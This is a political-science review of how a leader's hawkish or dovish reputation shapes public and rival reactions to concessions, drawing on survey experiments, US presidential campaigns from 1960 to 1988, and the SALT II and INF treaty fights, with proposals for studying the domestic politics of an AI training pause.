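A concession leads to a rapprochement only if the rival responds in kind, and the reputation that protects a hawk at home may cause suspicion abroad. While voters at home consider whether the offer is wise, people in the rival state consider whether the leader is sincere, and a history of hostility makes the leader seem less so. Mattes and Weeks (2022), in *Reacting to the Olive Branch*, tested this by studying how Americans respond to peace offers from a foreign rival.

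Two experiments in April and May 2021 had 2,389 and 2,186 respondents. Respondents read about a fictional Russian leader in 2027 who was known for preferring either military or diplomatic solutions. The leader announced that Russia would close some of its Arctic bases and might close more. In one experiment the United States was the stronger power in the Arctic, with nine bases to Russia's seven, and in the other the numbers were reversed. Russia closed either one base or all but two. Respondents then said whether the American president should build more bases, keep the same number or close some.

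| Stronger side in the Arctic | Bases Russia closed | Support for closing American bases | Extra support if the Russian leader was a dove |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 of 7 | 37% | 16 points |
| United States | 5 of 7 | 45% | 12 points |
| Russia | 1 of 9 | 18% | Under 3 points (not statistically significant) |
| Russia | 7 of 9 | 44% | 6 points |

When the United States was ahead, about 30% of respondents wanted to reciprocate if a hawk closed one base, and about 46% if a dove did. Respondents were also 31 points more likely to believe that the dove wanted peace than that the hawk did. Mattes and Weeks found no support for the idea that people preferred to deal with doves because doves are easier to exploit.

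When Russia was ahead and closed one base, respondents again found the dove far more sincere, by the same 31 points, yet few were willing to close American bases in return. Believing that a rival means well is not enough to make people reciprocate if doing so would leave their own country behind. When Russia closed seven of its nine bases, giving up its lead, support for reciprocating rose from 18% to 44%. The size of the concession then mattered much more than the leader's reputation.

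Closing five of seven bases instead of one made Americans more willing to reciprocate in general, but it narrowed the gap in perceived sincerity between doves and hawks only from 31 points to 28. Mattes and Weeks had expected the larger concession to help hawks most, because people who already trust a dove need less proof. The result fits poorly with the simple theory of costly signals, in which a large enough sacrifice should convince a rival no matter who makes it. An even larger concession might do that, but closing five of seven bases is already more than most leaders would consider.

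Whether a hawk's disadvantage abroad cancels the advantage at home depends on whether the main obstacle is domestic opposition or the rival's wariness. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a rival's government had a 46% chance of accepting a dove's offer and a 30% chance of accepting a hawk's. The hawk would then have to be about one and a half times as likely as the dove to get a deal through at home to have the better overall chance of success. That seems quite possible if domestic opposition is fierce and the rival is eager, but the dove looks like the better choice if the public at home already wants a deal and the rival is wary.

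Nixon's opening to China only partly fits the first of these situations. Beijing was eager, but the American public favoured the opening. Mattes and Weeks illustrate their findings with other leaders who fit them better, including the doves Willy Brandt of West Germany and Kim Dae-jung of South Korea, who started reconciliations with old enemies, and the hawk Fidel Castro, whose overtures to the United States failed. Doves who face heavy punishment at home may make an offer only when they have good reason to expect the rival to welcome it, which would make their record look better than it should.

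Clare (2014), in *Hawks, Doves, and International Cooperation*, argues that a dove who faces a hawkish opposition has more bargaining leverage, because the rival would rather make concessions now than see a less accommodating government take over. The rival need not trust the dove more or draw any conclusion about the dove's motives, so its concessions to an embattled leader are hard to read as proof that the leader's political losses at home worked as a signal.

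The 2021 experiments leave that question open because, although the Russian leader gave up something of military value, respondents weren't told how Russians had reacted to the offer. Mattes and Weeks suggest that news of criticism at home might make people doubt that a dove's peace would last, while strong domestic support might make them more comfortable with a hawk. If so, visible domestic backlash could weaken an offer even while showing that the leader was sincere.

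### How far the results travel

The fictional presidents had clear reputations, which real presidents often lack. In December 2023, YouGov found that 51% of Americans called George W. Bush a hawk, down from 63% in 2014, although he had invaded Iraq. Over the same period, fewer people classified Republican presidents in general as hawks or Democratic ones as doves. In a 2026 YouGov experiment, including the labels "hawk" and "dove" in the question changed how some people described their own views.

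Scholars disagreed over what this meant for Trump in 2018. Mattes and Weeks thought his hostility to North Korea would help him at home, and that even a failed summit would hurt him less than it would have hurt Barack Obama. Sarah Kreps, Elizabeth Saunders and Schultz argued he could not count on a hawk's advantage.

Respondents also rated the leader's job performance within minutes of reading about the gesture. By election day, voters have had months to forget about Arctic bases and are also considering prices, taxes and candidates. The 35-point rise in disapproval therefore probably overstates how much of the vote a dove would lose after a similar gesture. It may be a better guide to public reaction in the first few weeks, when a leader is deciding whether to press on.

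The most serious omission is organised opposition. Participants in the 2017 experiment read no attacks on Richards by a general, a senator or a challenger in his own party. Nixon's record helped him largely because prominent conservatives such as Reagan chose not to fight him, and a survey of individual voters cannot measure that effect. If critics spare hawks, the hawk's true advantage may be larger than 23 points. Doves may also have to offer extra inducements, a "ratification premium", to get an arms treaty through the Senate. But a determined campaign against any concession might cancel the effect of a leader's reputation entirely.

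For *Under Pressure*, Cerny and Truex (2024) interviewed more than 50 American foreign policy professionals and surveyed nearly 500. They found a wider range of opinion on China than claims of a rigid consensus suggest, but many participants described some groupthink or "hawkflation", and about a quarter of those surveyed reported professional pressure. If a president conceded something to Beijing, some experts in Washington who supported the decision might therefore not say so.

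The experiments also come from one democracy. Goldfien argues that a hawk's reputation should matter less where informed elites can remove the leader, which is a reason not to apply the 23-point figure to Russia or China.

### What an AI experiment would need to vary

Voters can picture what withdrawing troops or bases means. An experiment about AI would have to vary the concession, because a leader gives up very different things by pausing the training of large models, licensing chip exports or agreeing to hold talks. A hawk's reputation might protect a president who agreed to a pause but do little for one who approved chip sales, if voters thought the president was doing the chipmakers a favour. Some descriptions of the sale would therefore need to mention the companies' profits and others omit them.

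A survey experiment on an AI pause would need to vary the leader's reputation on AI as well as hawkishness towards China. For a president who is hostile to China and also worried about AI, a pause would be out of character on China but in character on AI. If voters reward leaders for acting against type, the most persuasive advocate of a pause might be someone known both for confronting China and for promoting the AI industry.

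The experiment would also have to vary the balance of capability, which strongly affected the Arctic results, and the outcome. In 2017, respondents learned that China had either reciprocated or taken advantage. With a pause in AI training, it might take months to find out which China had done, so some respondents should learn that the evidence is unclear and that the president's critics are accusing China of cheating. Others should read that inspectors have access to Chinese data centres, to test whether inspection reduces the political damage to the president at home.

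Such a study would need many more people. Testing the hawk's advantage for three AI concessions takes eight groups, because hawks and doves must each be shown making each concession and keeping existing policy. At 300 people per group, that is 2,400 people. Showing each version both with and without an attack by the opposition doubles the total to 4,800, and researchers could still detect a change in the hawk's advantage only if it exceeded roughly 16 points.

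A companion survey would have respondents judge a rival leader's offer, as Mattes and Weeks did in 2021. Everyone would read about the same Chinese offer to limit military AI. One group would also read that senior officers in Beijing had welcomed it, a second group would read that the officers were furious and the leader's position was in danger, and a third would read nothing about the reaction. Respondents would then rate separately whether the leader was sincere and whether the offer would last, because anger at home might make them more confident of one and less confident of the other.

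## Charges of weakness in US presidential campaigns, 1960–1988

In a real campaign, unlike in the Arctic experiments, opponents spend months telling voters that a candidate is weak. This happened in the US presidential elections of 1960, 1976, 1980, 1984 and 1988, and each time the candidate accused of weakness lost. It is unclear how much the charge contributed to these losses, because each loser also faced another disadvantage, such as a recession, a scandal or a popular incumbent. In 1964, voters overwhelmingly rejected the more hawkish candidate. Politicians have nonetheless often concluded that voters punish weakness.

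| Year | Main foreign policy charge | Popular vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | Kennedy: Republicans let Moscow get ahead in missiles | Kennedy 49.7%, Nixon 49.6% |
| 1964 | Johnson: Goldwater might start a nuclear war | Johnson 61.1%, Goldwater 38.5% |
| 1976 | Reagan, in the primaries: Ford gives too much to Moscow | Carter 50.1%, Ford 48.0% |
| 1980 | Reagan: Carter let American power decline | Reagan 50.8%, Carter 41.0% |
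| 1984 | Reagan: Democrats would bring back the weakness of 1980 | Reagan 58.8%, Mondale 40.6% |
| 1988 | Bush: Dukakis would neglect defence | Bush 53.4%, Dukakis 45.6% |

### Kennedy and the missile gap, 1960

After the Soviet Union tested long-range missiles in 1957, Democrats began claiming that it would soon have far more of them than the United States. *Does Foreign Policy Really Matter?* (Hess, 1980) describes how this claim of a "missile gap" lost its qualifications as it passed from the Pentagon to Congress and then to the campaign trail. John F. Kennedy, then a senator, used it against Nixon, Dwight Eisenhower's vice president. Less than a month after Kennedy took office, his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, who had by then seen the classified evidence, told reporters that there was no gap.

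Kennedy also promised to raise defence spending, although Gallup found that only 22% of voters thought the country spent too little. Friedman (2022), in *Issue-Image Tradeoffs and the Politics of Foreign Policy*, used the campaign's papers to explain why. One adviser, the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool, wrote that positions on particular issues would win few votes directly, and that Kennedy should use foreign affairs to show his knowledge and competence. The pollster Louis Harris liked the issue because it kept Nixon on the defensive. Nixon could not match the promise without repudiating Eisenhower, who had held military spending down. Another adviser, Arthur Schlesinger, warned that the tactic would fail if the Republicans nominated Nelson Rockefeller, the governor of New York, who was free to make the same promise.

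Some evidence suggests that the charge worked. Hess cites a study by James Sundquist of people who switched parties between 1956 and 1960, which ranked the missile gap second only to unemployment among the issues that helped the Democrats. However, people who switch parties for other reasons may repeat the campaign's arguments when an interviewer asks why. Kennedy's lead in the popular vote was so small that Nixon would have overtaken him if one voter in a thousand had changed sides. The missile gap could therefore have decided the election, as could unemployment or Kennedy's Catholicism.

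The Eisenhower administration denied that there was a missile gap but could not publish its best evidence. A president who slowed American AI development could face a similar charge, and might be unable to rebut it without revealing secret intelligence about Chinese laboratories.

### Looking strong

Friedman calls a promise like Kennedy's an issue-image tradeoff, a position that voters don't favour on its merits but that makes the candidate look like a strong leader. To find out how common this is, Friedman analysed answers from 8,480 people to the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, between 1980 and 2008. Respondents placed themselves and both presidential candidates on a seven-point scale of defence spending, and rated each candidate's leadership on a four-point scale. In every election except 1980, the median respondent wanted spending to stay the same.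 Even so, respondents who saw a difference between the candidates on defence spending rated the one they thought would spend more 0.34 points higher for strong leadership, on average. They were also more likely to vote for that candidate, even after Friedman controlled for their party, ideology and own views on the defence budget.

Friedman also calls this electoral benefit a "hawk's advantage", but it differs from the protection that a hawkish reputation gives a leader who makes a concession. Friedman estimates that perceptions of strength explain about half of the benefit, though the share could be anywhere from a quarter to all of it. Perceptions of a candidate's decency or compassion don't explain it.

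Voters may rate a candidate as strong because they already like that candidate, so Friedman also ran an experiment with 1,000 Americans in 2021. They rated invented candidates who each held five foreign policy positions, drawn at random from 52. On a four-point scale of strength, candidates with five hawkish positions scored 0.41 points higher than those with five dovish ones, although respondents agreed with hawkish and dovish candidates about equally. The pattern held for all 26 issues in the experiment. For example, candidates who wanted to keep troops in Afghanistan looked stronger than those who wanted to withdraw them, even though respondents did not favour keeping them there.

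The experiment is good evidence that hawkish positions make candidates look strong, but Friedman did not ask respondents how they would vote. In the election surveys, the effect on perceived strength was modest, enough to matter in a close election but not to cause a landslide. A typical difference in where voters placed the two candidates on defence spending changed their ratings of the candidates' strength by 0.07 points, while a typical difference in party loyalty changed them by 0.51.

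These results suggest that someone could favour a pause in AI training and still think less of the president who proposed it. A poll showing majority support for a pause would therefore not prove that proposing one is politically safe.

### Goldwater, 1964

President Lyndon Johnson's campaign presented Barry Goldwater, a Republican senator, as a man who might start a nuclear war. Its best-known advertisement, which ran only once, cut from a girl picking the petals off a daisy to a mushroom cloud. Goldwater had left himself open to this charge by writing in 1960 that America's aim in the struggle with communism should be victory, not peace.

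Fear of war contributed to Johnson's enormous majority, but so did the growing economy, the country's mourning for Kennedy, and Goldwater's vote against the Civil Rights Act. According to Hess, Nixon won 59% of the black vote in Atlanta in 1960, while Goldwater won less than 1% in 1964.

Johnson did not campaign as a dove, either. In August 1964 he asked Congress for the Tonkin Gulf resolution, which gave him open-ended authority to use force in Vietnam. Approval of his handling of Vietnam then rose from 42% to 72% in the Harris poll. Friedman argues in *How The "Commander-in-Chief Test" Distorts the Politics of U.S. Foreign Policy* that Johnson wanted to rebut the charge that he was soft on communism, even though voters did not support escalating the war. Johnson also told voters that he would not send American boys to do the fighting. This mixture of toughness and reassurance helped him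 in the November election, but he later used the resolution as authority for the war he had promised to avoid.

The election therefore provides little evidence of how voters would have treated a president who made a concession to Moscow. It does suggest that a candidate can lose by seeming too eager for confrontation, a risk Ronald Reagan's advisers remembered in 1980.

### Ford and the word "détente", 1976

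Gerald Ford became president when Nixon resigned, and inherited détente, the policy of easing tension with the Soviet Union through negotiation. In November 1975, before the primaries began, he said of the policy's name in a television interview, "I am not sure that is the best word" (Office of the Historian, *Editorial Note*). Reagan, his challenger for the Republican nomination, attacked both détente and Ford's negotiations over the future of the Panama Canal. Mason (2017), in *The Domestic Politics of War and Peace*, writes that the attacks on détente roused Republican voters more than any other issue.

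In early March 1976, Ford stopped using the word "détente" and adopted "peace through strength", which National Review (2006) describes as Reagan's preferred phrase. When reporters asked him about Reagan's criticism, Ford used the phrase twice and boasted of the largest military budget in the country's history (*Exchange With Reporters on Arrival at Sarasota, Florida*).

Ford changed his language because he feared losing, before he had lost any primaries. According to the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library and Museum, he won the first five, including New Hampshire and Florida, before Reagan upset him in North Carolina. The change did not satisfy his critics, since Reagan went on to win Texas, Indiana, Georgia and Alabama. Ford won the nomination at the convention by only 1,187 delegates to 1,070, according to the Grateful American Foundation.

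Ford feared Republican primary voters, who were not typical of the country. Most Americans supported the aim of the policy whose name he had stopped using. *The Polls*, Smith's collection of survey results on the Soviet Union, reports that in June 1976 some 37% of Americans wanted the government to make a major effort to improve relations with Moscow, 45% wanted some effort, and only 13% thought no particular effort was necessary.

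A charge of weakness did hurt Ford in the autumn. In a televised debate with Jimmy Carter, the Democratic candidate, Ford denied that the Soviet Union dominated Eastern Europe. Hess's article describes a survey in which 44% of viewers interviewed immediately afterwards thought Ford had done the better job, against 35% for Carter. By the following evening, after a day of news coverage, 61% thought Carter had. Most viewers evidently did not see the remark as a disaster until journalists described it as one. Even so, Hess attributes Ford's defeat mainly to Watergate, and Carter won after promising to cut defence spending.

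### Carter and Reagan, 1980

Carter ran for re-election while Iran held American hostages and Soviet troops occupied Afghanistan. Reagan asked voters whether the country was as respected and as strong as it had been four years earlier. He also asked whether they were better off, at a time when inflation exceeded 12%, eight million people were unemployed and average family income had fallen by 5% in real terms since Carter took office.

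In a University of Michigan survey that Mason cites, 56% of voters named the economy as the most important issue and almost a third named defence. A *New York Times* exit poll found that most voters wanted a tougher line on the Soviet Union even at greater risk of war. Reagan won 70% of these voters, and Carter won 64% of those who disagreed. But some of Reagan's voters may have chosen him for other reasons and then adopted his view of the Soviet Union.

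Mason also summarises two attempts to measure how much foreign policy affects presidential approval and voting. Miroslav Nincic and Barbara Hinckley modelled presidential approval between 1977 and 1987. They found that a 3% rise in approval of a president's foreign policy raised overall approval by 1%, as did a 1.5% rise in approval of economic policy. Foreign policy therefore mattered a good deal, though only about half as much as economic policy. On these figures, a concession that cut approval of a president's foreign policy by 10% would cut overall approval by about 3%. John Aldrich, John Sullivan and Eugene Borgida concluded that foreign policy had a large effect on the 1980 vote because the issue was prominent and the candidates differed clearly.

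None of this evidence isolates the effect of a concession. The closest test is the fate of members of Congress who supported the treaties that handed over the Panama Canal. Conservative groups, which had helped add 400,000 names to a leading activist's mailing lists, campaigned hard against them in 1978 and 1980. Mason judges that the issue seemed to matter in only two Senate defeats, those of Thomas McIntyre in New Hampshire and Robert Morgan in North Carolina. The campaign was much better at organising activists than at removing legislators. Presidents may be more exposed, because voters hold them more responsible for foreign policy.

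Carter tried to protect himself by becoming tougher. He supported higher defence spending, withdrew the SALT II arms treaty from Senate consideration and, in July 1980, signed a directive calling for a nuclear build-up. Many voters still believed that he opposed more military spending, while Soviet officials took the directive as one of several signs of a new era of confrontation.

Carter's more effective tactic was to attack Reagan as a danger to peace. In a Gallup survey taken during the primaries and cited by the Hoover Institution, 46% of respondents thought Carter more likely to keep the country out of war. Reagan's pollster, Richard Wirthlin, saw that voters admired Reagan's strength but feared he would be too quick to use nuclear weapons, and advised him to stress peace. By mid-October Carter had pulled even in the polls, although his attacks damaged his own reputation for decency.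 Reagan pulled ahead in the last week, after a debate in which he spoke repeatedly of peace and after hopes for the hostages' release had risen and fallen. As many as 37% of voters told Gallup they had decided that week. Pollsters for both candidates thought dissatisfaction with Carter's record, above all on the economy, had determined the result.

### A public that leans the other way

By 1980, support had grown among Americans both for higher defence spending and for better relations with Moscow. According to Smith's figures, the share who thought the country spent too little on defence rose from 12% in 1973 to 29% in 1978 and 60% in early 1980. In June 1980, with support for a build-up near its height, 47% wanted a major effort to improve relations with Moscow, up from 33% in 1974. By 1982, with Reagan in office and the military budget rising, the share who thought defence spending was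 too low had fallen to 31%.

Nincic (1988), in *The United States, the Soviet Union, and the Politics of Opposites*, proposes an explanation in which most people want a combination of toughness and conciliation, and worry more about whichever one the president seems to be neglecting. They therefore press a dovish president to be firmer and a hawkish one to be more conciliatory. Nincic tested this by comparing changes in public approval of presidents' Soviet policy with shifts in that policy toward toughness or conciliation.

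The evidence on approval covers mainly Carter and Reagan, and Nincic had to rely on Harris polls for one and Gallup polls for the other. Events could also explain much of the movement in opinion. The invasion of Afghanistan would probably have increased support for military spending under any president. And people who disapproved of a president's policy towards Moscow did not necessarily vote against him.

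If Nincic is right, a hawk's advantage does not depend entirely on trust. Voters may welcome a hawk's concession because they have had plenty of toughness, whether or not they trust the hawk's judgment. The advantage should then shrink as concessions accumulate, while a dove who has been firm for a few years should find it somewhat easier to make one. The experiments on hawks and doves could not detect this, because each respondent read about a single gesture.

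### Mondale in 1984 and Dukakis in 1988

Walter Mondale, who had been Carter's vice president, supported a verified nuclear freeze, under which both superpowers would stop testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons. This was not a unilateral concession, and the difference was very important to the public. In three polls between December 1981 and May 1982 that Smith collected, only 12% to 14% of Americans wanted the United States to move towards nuclear disarmament on its own. About half wanted it to do so if the Soviet Union did too, and just over a quarter opposed disarmament altogether. Smith notes that people strongly supported the freeze movement's goal but insisted that reductions be equitable and verifiable.

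In 1984, Reagan ran as the man who had restored American strength. *Foreign Policy*, a campaign advertisement archived by the Museum of the Moving Image, said that other nations had held America in contempt in 1980. His opponent, Walter Mondale, won only his home state of Minnesota and the District of Columbia.

Reagan's victory over Mondale in 1984 does not show that voters rejected the nuclear freeze. In Cooper (2025), in *Roundtable*, the political scientist Andrew Busch identifies two events that shaped the election before the campaign was fully under way: the economic recovery that began around December 1982, and the invasion of Grenada in late 1983, which took Reagan's approval above 50% for the first time in about two years. Mondale had also promised to raise taxes. Grenada suggests that voters rewarded a show of strength, but they could still have wanted an arms agreement.

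Reagan evidently did not think toughness alone would be enough. In January 1984 he called for arms negotiations and better relations with Moscow. *To the Center*, a chapter in a history of the later Cold War, attributes the shift that year to both domestic politics and the need to avert a major crisis. Nincic would expect such a shift from a hawkish president facing an election. The shift also left Mondale with less to offer voters worried about war.

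Michael Dukakis, the Democratic candidate in 1988, tried to look strong by riding in a tank. Vice President George H. W. Bush's campaign used the footage in an advertisement listing weapons Dukakis had opposed. Dukakis lost 40 states, but Bush also benefited from a growing economy, President Reagan's popularity and attacks on Dukakis over crime. Reagan had also just signed an arms treaty with Moscow, so voters who chose Bush were hardly rejecting cooperation.

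### How fear can stop a concession

The campaigns provide good evidence that candidates feared looking weak, but much poorer evidence that voters removed anyone for it. The fear can still prevent a concession, because a leader has to decide before knowing how voters will react. Suppose a president would accept a 10% risk of losing re-election to secure a pause in AI training. If the true risk is 3% but advisers who remember Carter put it at 20%, the president will not pursue the pause. No opponent will then campaign against it, and nobody will discover that the advisers overestimated the risk.

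The same process could hide a real danger, because if leaders make concessions only when they expect to survive them, few will lose office, even if voters would have punished bolder leaders severely. Goldfien notes evidence that dovish leaders may wait to pursue diplomacy with rivals until they are comfortably ahead in the polls. The absence of clear electoral punishment between 1960 and 1988 is therefore weak reassurance for a president with a narrow lead who is considering unilateral restraint.

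A president considering an AI pause can reduce the political risk. The disarmament polls suggest that a mutual pause with inspections would be far easier to defend than a unilateral one, and Reagan's experience in 1980 suggests that voters who want strength also want to hear about peace. Primary voters punished Ford for a policy whose aim the wider public favoured, so a president who has already secured the nomination, or who cannot run again, has less to fear from primary voters.

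A leader who overestimates how much voters will punish a concession could find it easier to convince a rival that the offer is sincere, because a signal's credibility depends on the political harm the leader expects from it. If a president proposed an AI pause a few months before an election, and Beijing knew that the president's advisers thought the proposal would lose the election, Beijing would have some reason to think the offer sincere, even if voters turned out not to mind.

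## Carter's and Reagan's arms treaties and the language of strength

In June 1979 Jimmy Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II, a treaty that capped each country's long-range nuclear missiles and bombers. Carter withdrew it from Senate consideration in January 1980, after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, and the Senate never voted on it. In December 1987 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges between about 300 and 3,400 miles. The Senate approved it the following May by 93 votes to 5.

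Both treaties were negotiated exchanges rather than unilateral concessions. They still help explain the political damage a unilateral concession can do, because a president who signs an arms treaty gives up weapons in return for a promise that many people at home don't believe. Critics of both treaties talked as if Washington had received nothing. Henry Jackson, a hawkish Democratic senator, compared SALT II with the 1938 Munich agreement, and the *Washington Times* compared Reagan with Neville Chamberlain, who had signed that agreement. A unilateral offer would presumably have done either president more damage.

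### What a dove pays for a treaty

Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018) argue in *The Ratification Premium* that a dove can get an arms treaty through the Senate but has to offer more in return than a hawk does. They call this extra amount a ratification premium, and it is usually military spending in areas the treaty doesn't cover.

Their model has three Americans in it: the president, the senator whose vote will decide the matter, and a senator who is an expert on defence. The president and the expert know whether Moscow will keep its side of the treaty, and the deciding senator does not. Each of them judges an outcome by the same formula:

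value = (1 − own military share) + h × own military share / (own military share + rival's military share)

The first part is what the country has left after paying for its forces. The second is its share of whatever the two states are competing over. The weight h measures how much a person cares about that share, and it is high for hawks.

As an example with invented figures, suppose the United States spends 12% of its resources on its military and the Soviet Union spends 8%. Under a treaty, the United States would cut its share to 8% and the Soviet Union would cut its share to 7%.

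| | h | No treaty | Treaty, Moscow complies | Treaty, Moscow cheats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dovish president | 0.35 | 1.090 | 1.107 | 1.095 |
| Deciding senator | 0.55 | 1.210 | 1.213 | 1.195 |
| Expert senator | 0.80 | 1.360 | 1.347 | 1.320 |

The dove gains from signing even if Moscow cheats, because this president values the savings more than the lost advantage. The deciding senator wants the treaty only if Moscow complies. Like the voters in Goldfien's account, the senator learns nothing from a dove's signature. A president with an h of 0.55 would sign only if Moscow was going to comply.

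The expert could settle the senator's doubts but would be 0.013 worse off under the treaty even if Moscow complied. A treaty that Moscow honours is worth an extra 0.017 to the president, who can therefore compensate the expert with something the expert values, such as a new weapon, and still benefit. If Moscow was going to cheat, the expert would want 0.040, three times as much, and the president would gain only 0.005 from the treaty and wouldn't offer that much. The deciding senator can therefore trust the expert's endorsement while knowing that the president secured it with a concession, provided the concession was small.

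In the formal appendix, Kreps and colleagues show that more dovish presidents choose deeper cuts and have to make more concessions at home to get them approved. Party rivalry also increases these concessions, because an expert who wants to deny the president a victory behaves exactly like a more hawkish one. A Democratic president therefore has to concede more when the Senate is polarised, even if nobody's views on Moscow have changed.

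The argument is weaker if the deciding senator also benefits from the payment, because the president could then buy that vote even when Moscow was going to cheat. A bigger defence budget brings contracts to many states, so real senators may support a treaty package for reasons that have little to do with Moscow. An endorsement bought with military spending is therefore probably weaker evidence that Moscow will comply than it is in the model.

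### Carter's missile and Carter's budget

Carter negotiated SALT II with a reputation as a dove. He had promised in his inaugural address to move towards eliminating all nuclear weapons, and soon afterwards he cancelled the B-1 bomber. His secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, later called that decision "politically costly", because critics took it as evidence that Carter was practising unilateral arms control. The Heritage Foundation's *SALT II* also used Carter's own words against the treaty, quoting his remark in January 1979 that it might lay a basis for "increased friendship" with the Soviet Union.

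Papers in the Carter library show that in November 1978 Madeleine Albright, who handled relations with Congress for the National Security Council, warned that the administration had to keep every vote it had and win over 20 of the 24 undecided senators.

Conservatives were watching the MX in particular, a large new missile that the air force hoped to move between shelters so that a Soviet attack could not destroy it. In *The MX Mobile Missile*, the activist Phyllis Schlafly accused Carter's defence secretary of preparing to abandon the mobile version to make future arms talks easier. On 8 June 1979, less than two weeks before Carter signed SALT II, the White House announced that it would build a full-scale MX on mobile launchers. In *Remarks by the Deputy Press Secretary on the President's Decision* (1979), the spokesman Rex Granum pointed out that the treaty permitted the missile and argued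 that building it would make deep cuts in the next treaty more likely. The White House denied that it had timed the decision to win over senators. According to the New York Review of Books, it undoubtedly had, and the missile would have made the treaty hard to operate even if the Senate had approved it.

The MX did not win Carter the endorsement of any hawk. He had already tried to please Jackson by giving Edward Rowny, a general close to the senator, a seat on the negotiating team, but Rowny resigned on the eve of the signing. Howard Baker, the Senate Republican leader, wanted to run for president. White House aides hoped he would support the treaty at a "huge and well-publicized price", but he came out against it on 27 June.

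Sam Nunn, a Democrat from Georgia whom other senators trusted on military questions, offered to support the treaty in return for a larger defence budget. Carter had asked for growth of 3% a year after inflation, and on 2 August Nunn and two colleagues asked for at least 4% to 5%. Carter resisted for months. Nunn wanted more than the Pentagon had requested, inflation was high, and three liberal senators had warned Carter against building up arms that the treaty did not cover. He conceded a little in October and on 12 December announced an increase of about 4%. If Congress had kept up the extra percentage point for five years, the defence budget would have ended up about 5% larger than Carter had planned.

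Five days after the announcement, Nunn and 18 other senators wrote to Carter complaining that the country was still losing ground to the Soviet Union. The spending increase Carter needed to offer to win votes for the treaty had been growing since August, when news of a Soviet brigade in Cuba made senators doubt both Moscow's intentions and the ability of American intelligence to catch Soviet cheating. After the invasion of Afghanistan, no spending increase Carter could have offered would have persuaded enough senators that the treaty was safe.

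Kreps and colleagues conclude that Carter came close. They cite the political scientist Dan Caldwell, who thinks the Senate would have approved the treaty in the second half of August. But the Foreign Relations Committee backed it by only 9 votes to 6 in November, a margin short of the two thirds needed on the Senate floor. Miller (1984) adds in *Politics over Promise* that even senators who liked the treaty were glad to avoid a vote once they saw how strongly the public opposed it. In a poll by the Committee on the Present Danger, which campaigned against SALT II, only 20% of respondents supported the treaty as it stood. A poll by an opponent deserves some suspicion, but this one suggests that Nunn's endorsement might not have been enough.

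In the model, the treaty and the payment take effect together or not at all, but Carter had no such protection. The treaty lapsed while the MX went ahead, so Moscow faced a new American missile without a ratified treaty to limit its effects. Under Reagan, opponents in Congress cut the MX back from a planned 200 missiles in protected positions to 50 in existing, vulnerable silos (Zwart 2012).

Richard Nixon had won support for the first SALT agreements in 1972 with much smaller concessions at home. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior military officers, demanded a new submarine and the B-1 bomber, and Henry Kissinger later said the administration had been "determined to do anyway" what they asked. Jackson accepted a promise that the next treaty would fix the faults of the 1972 agreements, which left Nixon's successors to deal with them. The Senate approved the main treaty by 88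 to 2.

Kreps and colleagues find a similar contrast after the Cold War. The Senate approved George W. Bush's 2002 arms treaty with Russia with no votes against. It approved Barack Obama's New START, a similar treaty in many respects, by 71 votes to 26, and only after he had promised about $85 billion over ten years to modernise the nuclear arsenal. Obama had raised his offer partly to win over the Republican senator Jon Kyl, who still withheld his support.

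Two pairs of treaties are too few to separate the effect of a president's reputation from that of other changes. Senators had more reason to distrust Moscow in 1979 than in 1972. They also had more reason in 2010 than in 2002, since Russia had invaded Georgia between those years. Even so, the archives make it hard to argue that reputation was irrelevant. Nixon himself wanted the weapons he gave the generals, whereas Carter had publicly refused to spend the money he ended up giving Nunn.

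### The conservative attack on Reagan

In 1981 Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which both sides would give up all their intermediate-range missiles. Time's *Now Super Zero* reported that nobody had expected Moscow to accept. By the spring of 1987 a version of it was close to becoming a treaty, and some of Reagan's longest-standing supporters were appalled.

In May 1987, *National Review*, which had done much to make Reagan president, put "Reagan's Suicide Pact" on its cover. Granieri recounts in *It's Only Easy in Retrospect* that the issue included a joint essay by Nixon and Kissinger, who had themselves angered William F. Buckley over China in 1971. Buckley sent Reagan an advance copy and assured him of his friendship. Jack Kemp, a Republican congressman and presidential candidate, argued in *INF Arms Control* (1987) that the INF treaty would endanger NATO. More expert critics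 worried that removing the missiles would leave western Europe exposed to the Soviet Union's larger conventional forces.

The activists were blunter. Days before the signing, Howard Phillips of the Conservative Caucus and the fundraiser Richard Viguerie announced an Anti-Appeasement Alliance with about 25 members. Reagan had just said on television that some of the treaty's opponents had, deep down, accepted that war was inevitable. Phillips responded by calling him a "useful idiot for Soviet propaganda", according to *Conservatives Hit Reagan on Treaty* in the Los Angeles Times. In 1988 the Caucus paid for an advertisement that likened Reagan to Chamberlain, according to *The Conservative Caucus in 1988 Reagan is Chamberlain* (2010) on the website Unredacted.

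Of the six Republicans running to succeed Reagan, only Vice President George Bush fully supported the treaty. Four opposed it, and Bob Dole, the party's leader in the Senate, declined to commit himself. Yet Time's *An Offer They Can Refuse* reported that 63% of Republicans liked the treaty, about the same share as in the country as a whole, and that support among Republicans likely to vote reached 77% in Iowa and 74% in New Hampshire. Time explained that long-shot candidates needed the committed conservatives who disliked it. Phillips and Viguerie had not been among Reagan's most constant supporters, and *Arms Pact Sparks Disagreement* in the Los Angeles Times pointed out that having a cause to fight for brought them donations.

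The attack also failed because few people in the government supported it. When Caspar Weinberger, the hawkish defence secretary who had championed the zero option in 1981, left office in November 1987, journalists suspected that he opposed the treaty, but he endorsed it. Rowny, who had resigned over SALT II, was now advising Reagan, and the National Institute for Public Policy quotes his argument that NATO would keep enough nuclear weapons to deter a Soviet attack. The Joint Chiefs raised no serious objection. Carter had tried to bargain for this kind of endorsement, but Reagan got it without giving anything in return. Kissinger and Alexander Haig, Reagan's first secretary of state, had serious doubts, but *GOP*, an article in the Los Angeles Times, predicted that critics of their standing would oppose any attempt to block ratification, because defeating the treaty would give Moscow a propaganda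 victory.

In the Senate, Jesse Helms of North Carolina led a small group that tried to amend the treaty so that Reagan would have to renegotiate it. Voteview (1988) records that one of his amendments lost 89 to 9. Senator Steve Symms wanted to delay the treaty until Reagan certified that Moscow was obeying SALT II, which the Senate had never approved. Voteview lists an 89 to 8 vote to set that proposal aside. Four Republicans and one Democrat voted against the treaty in the final vote.

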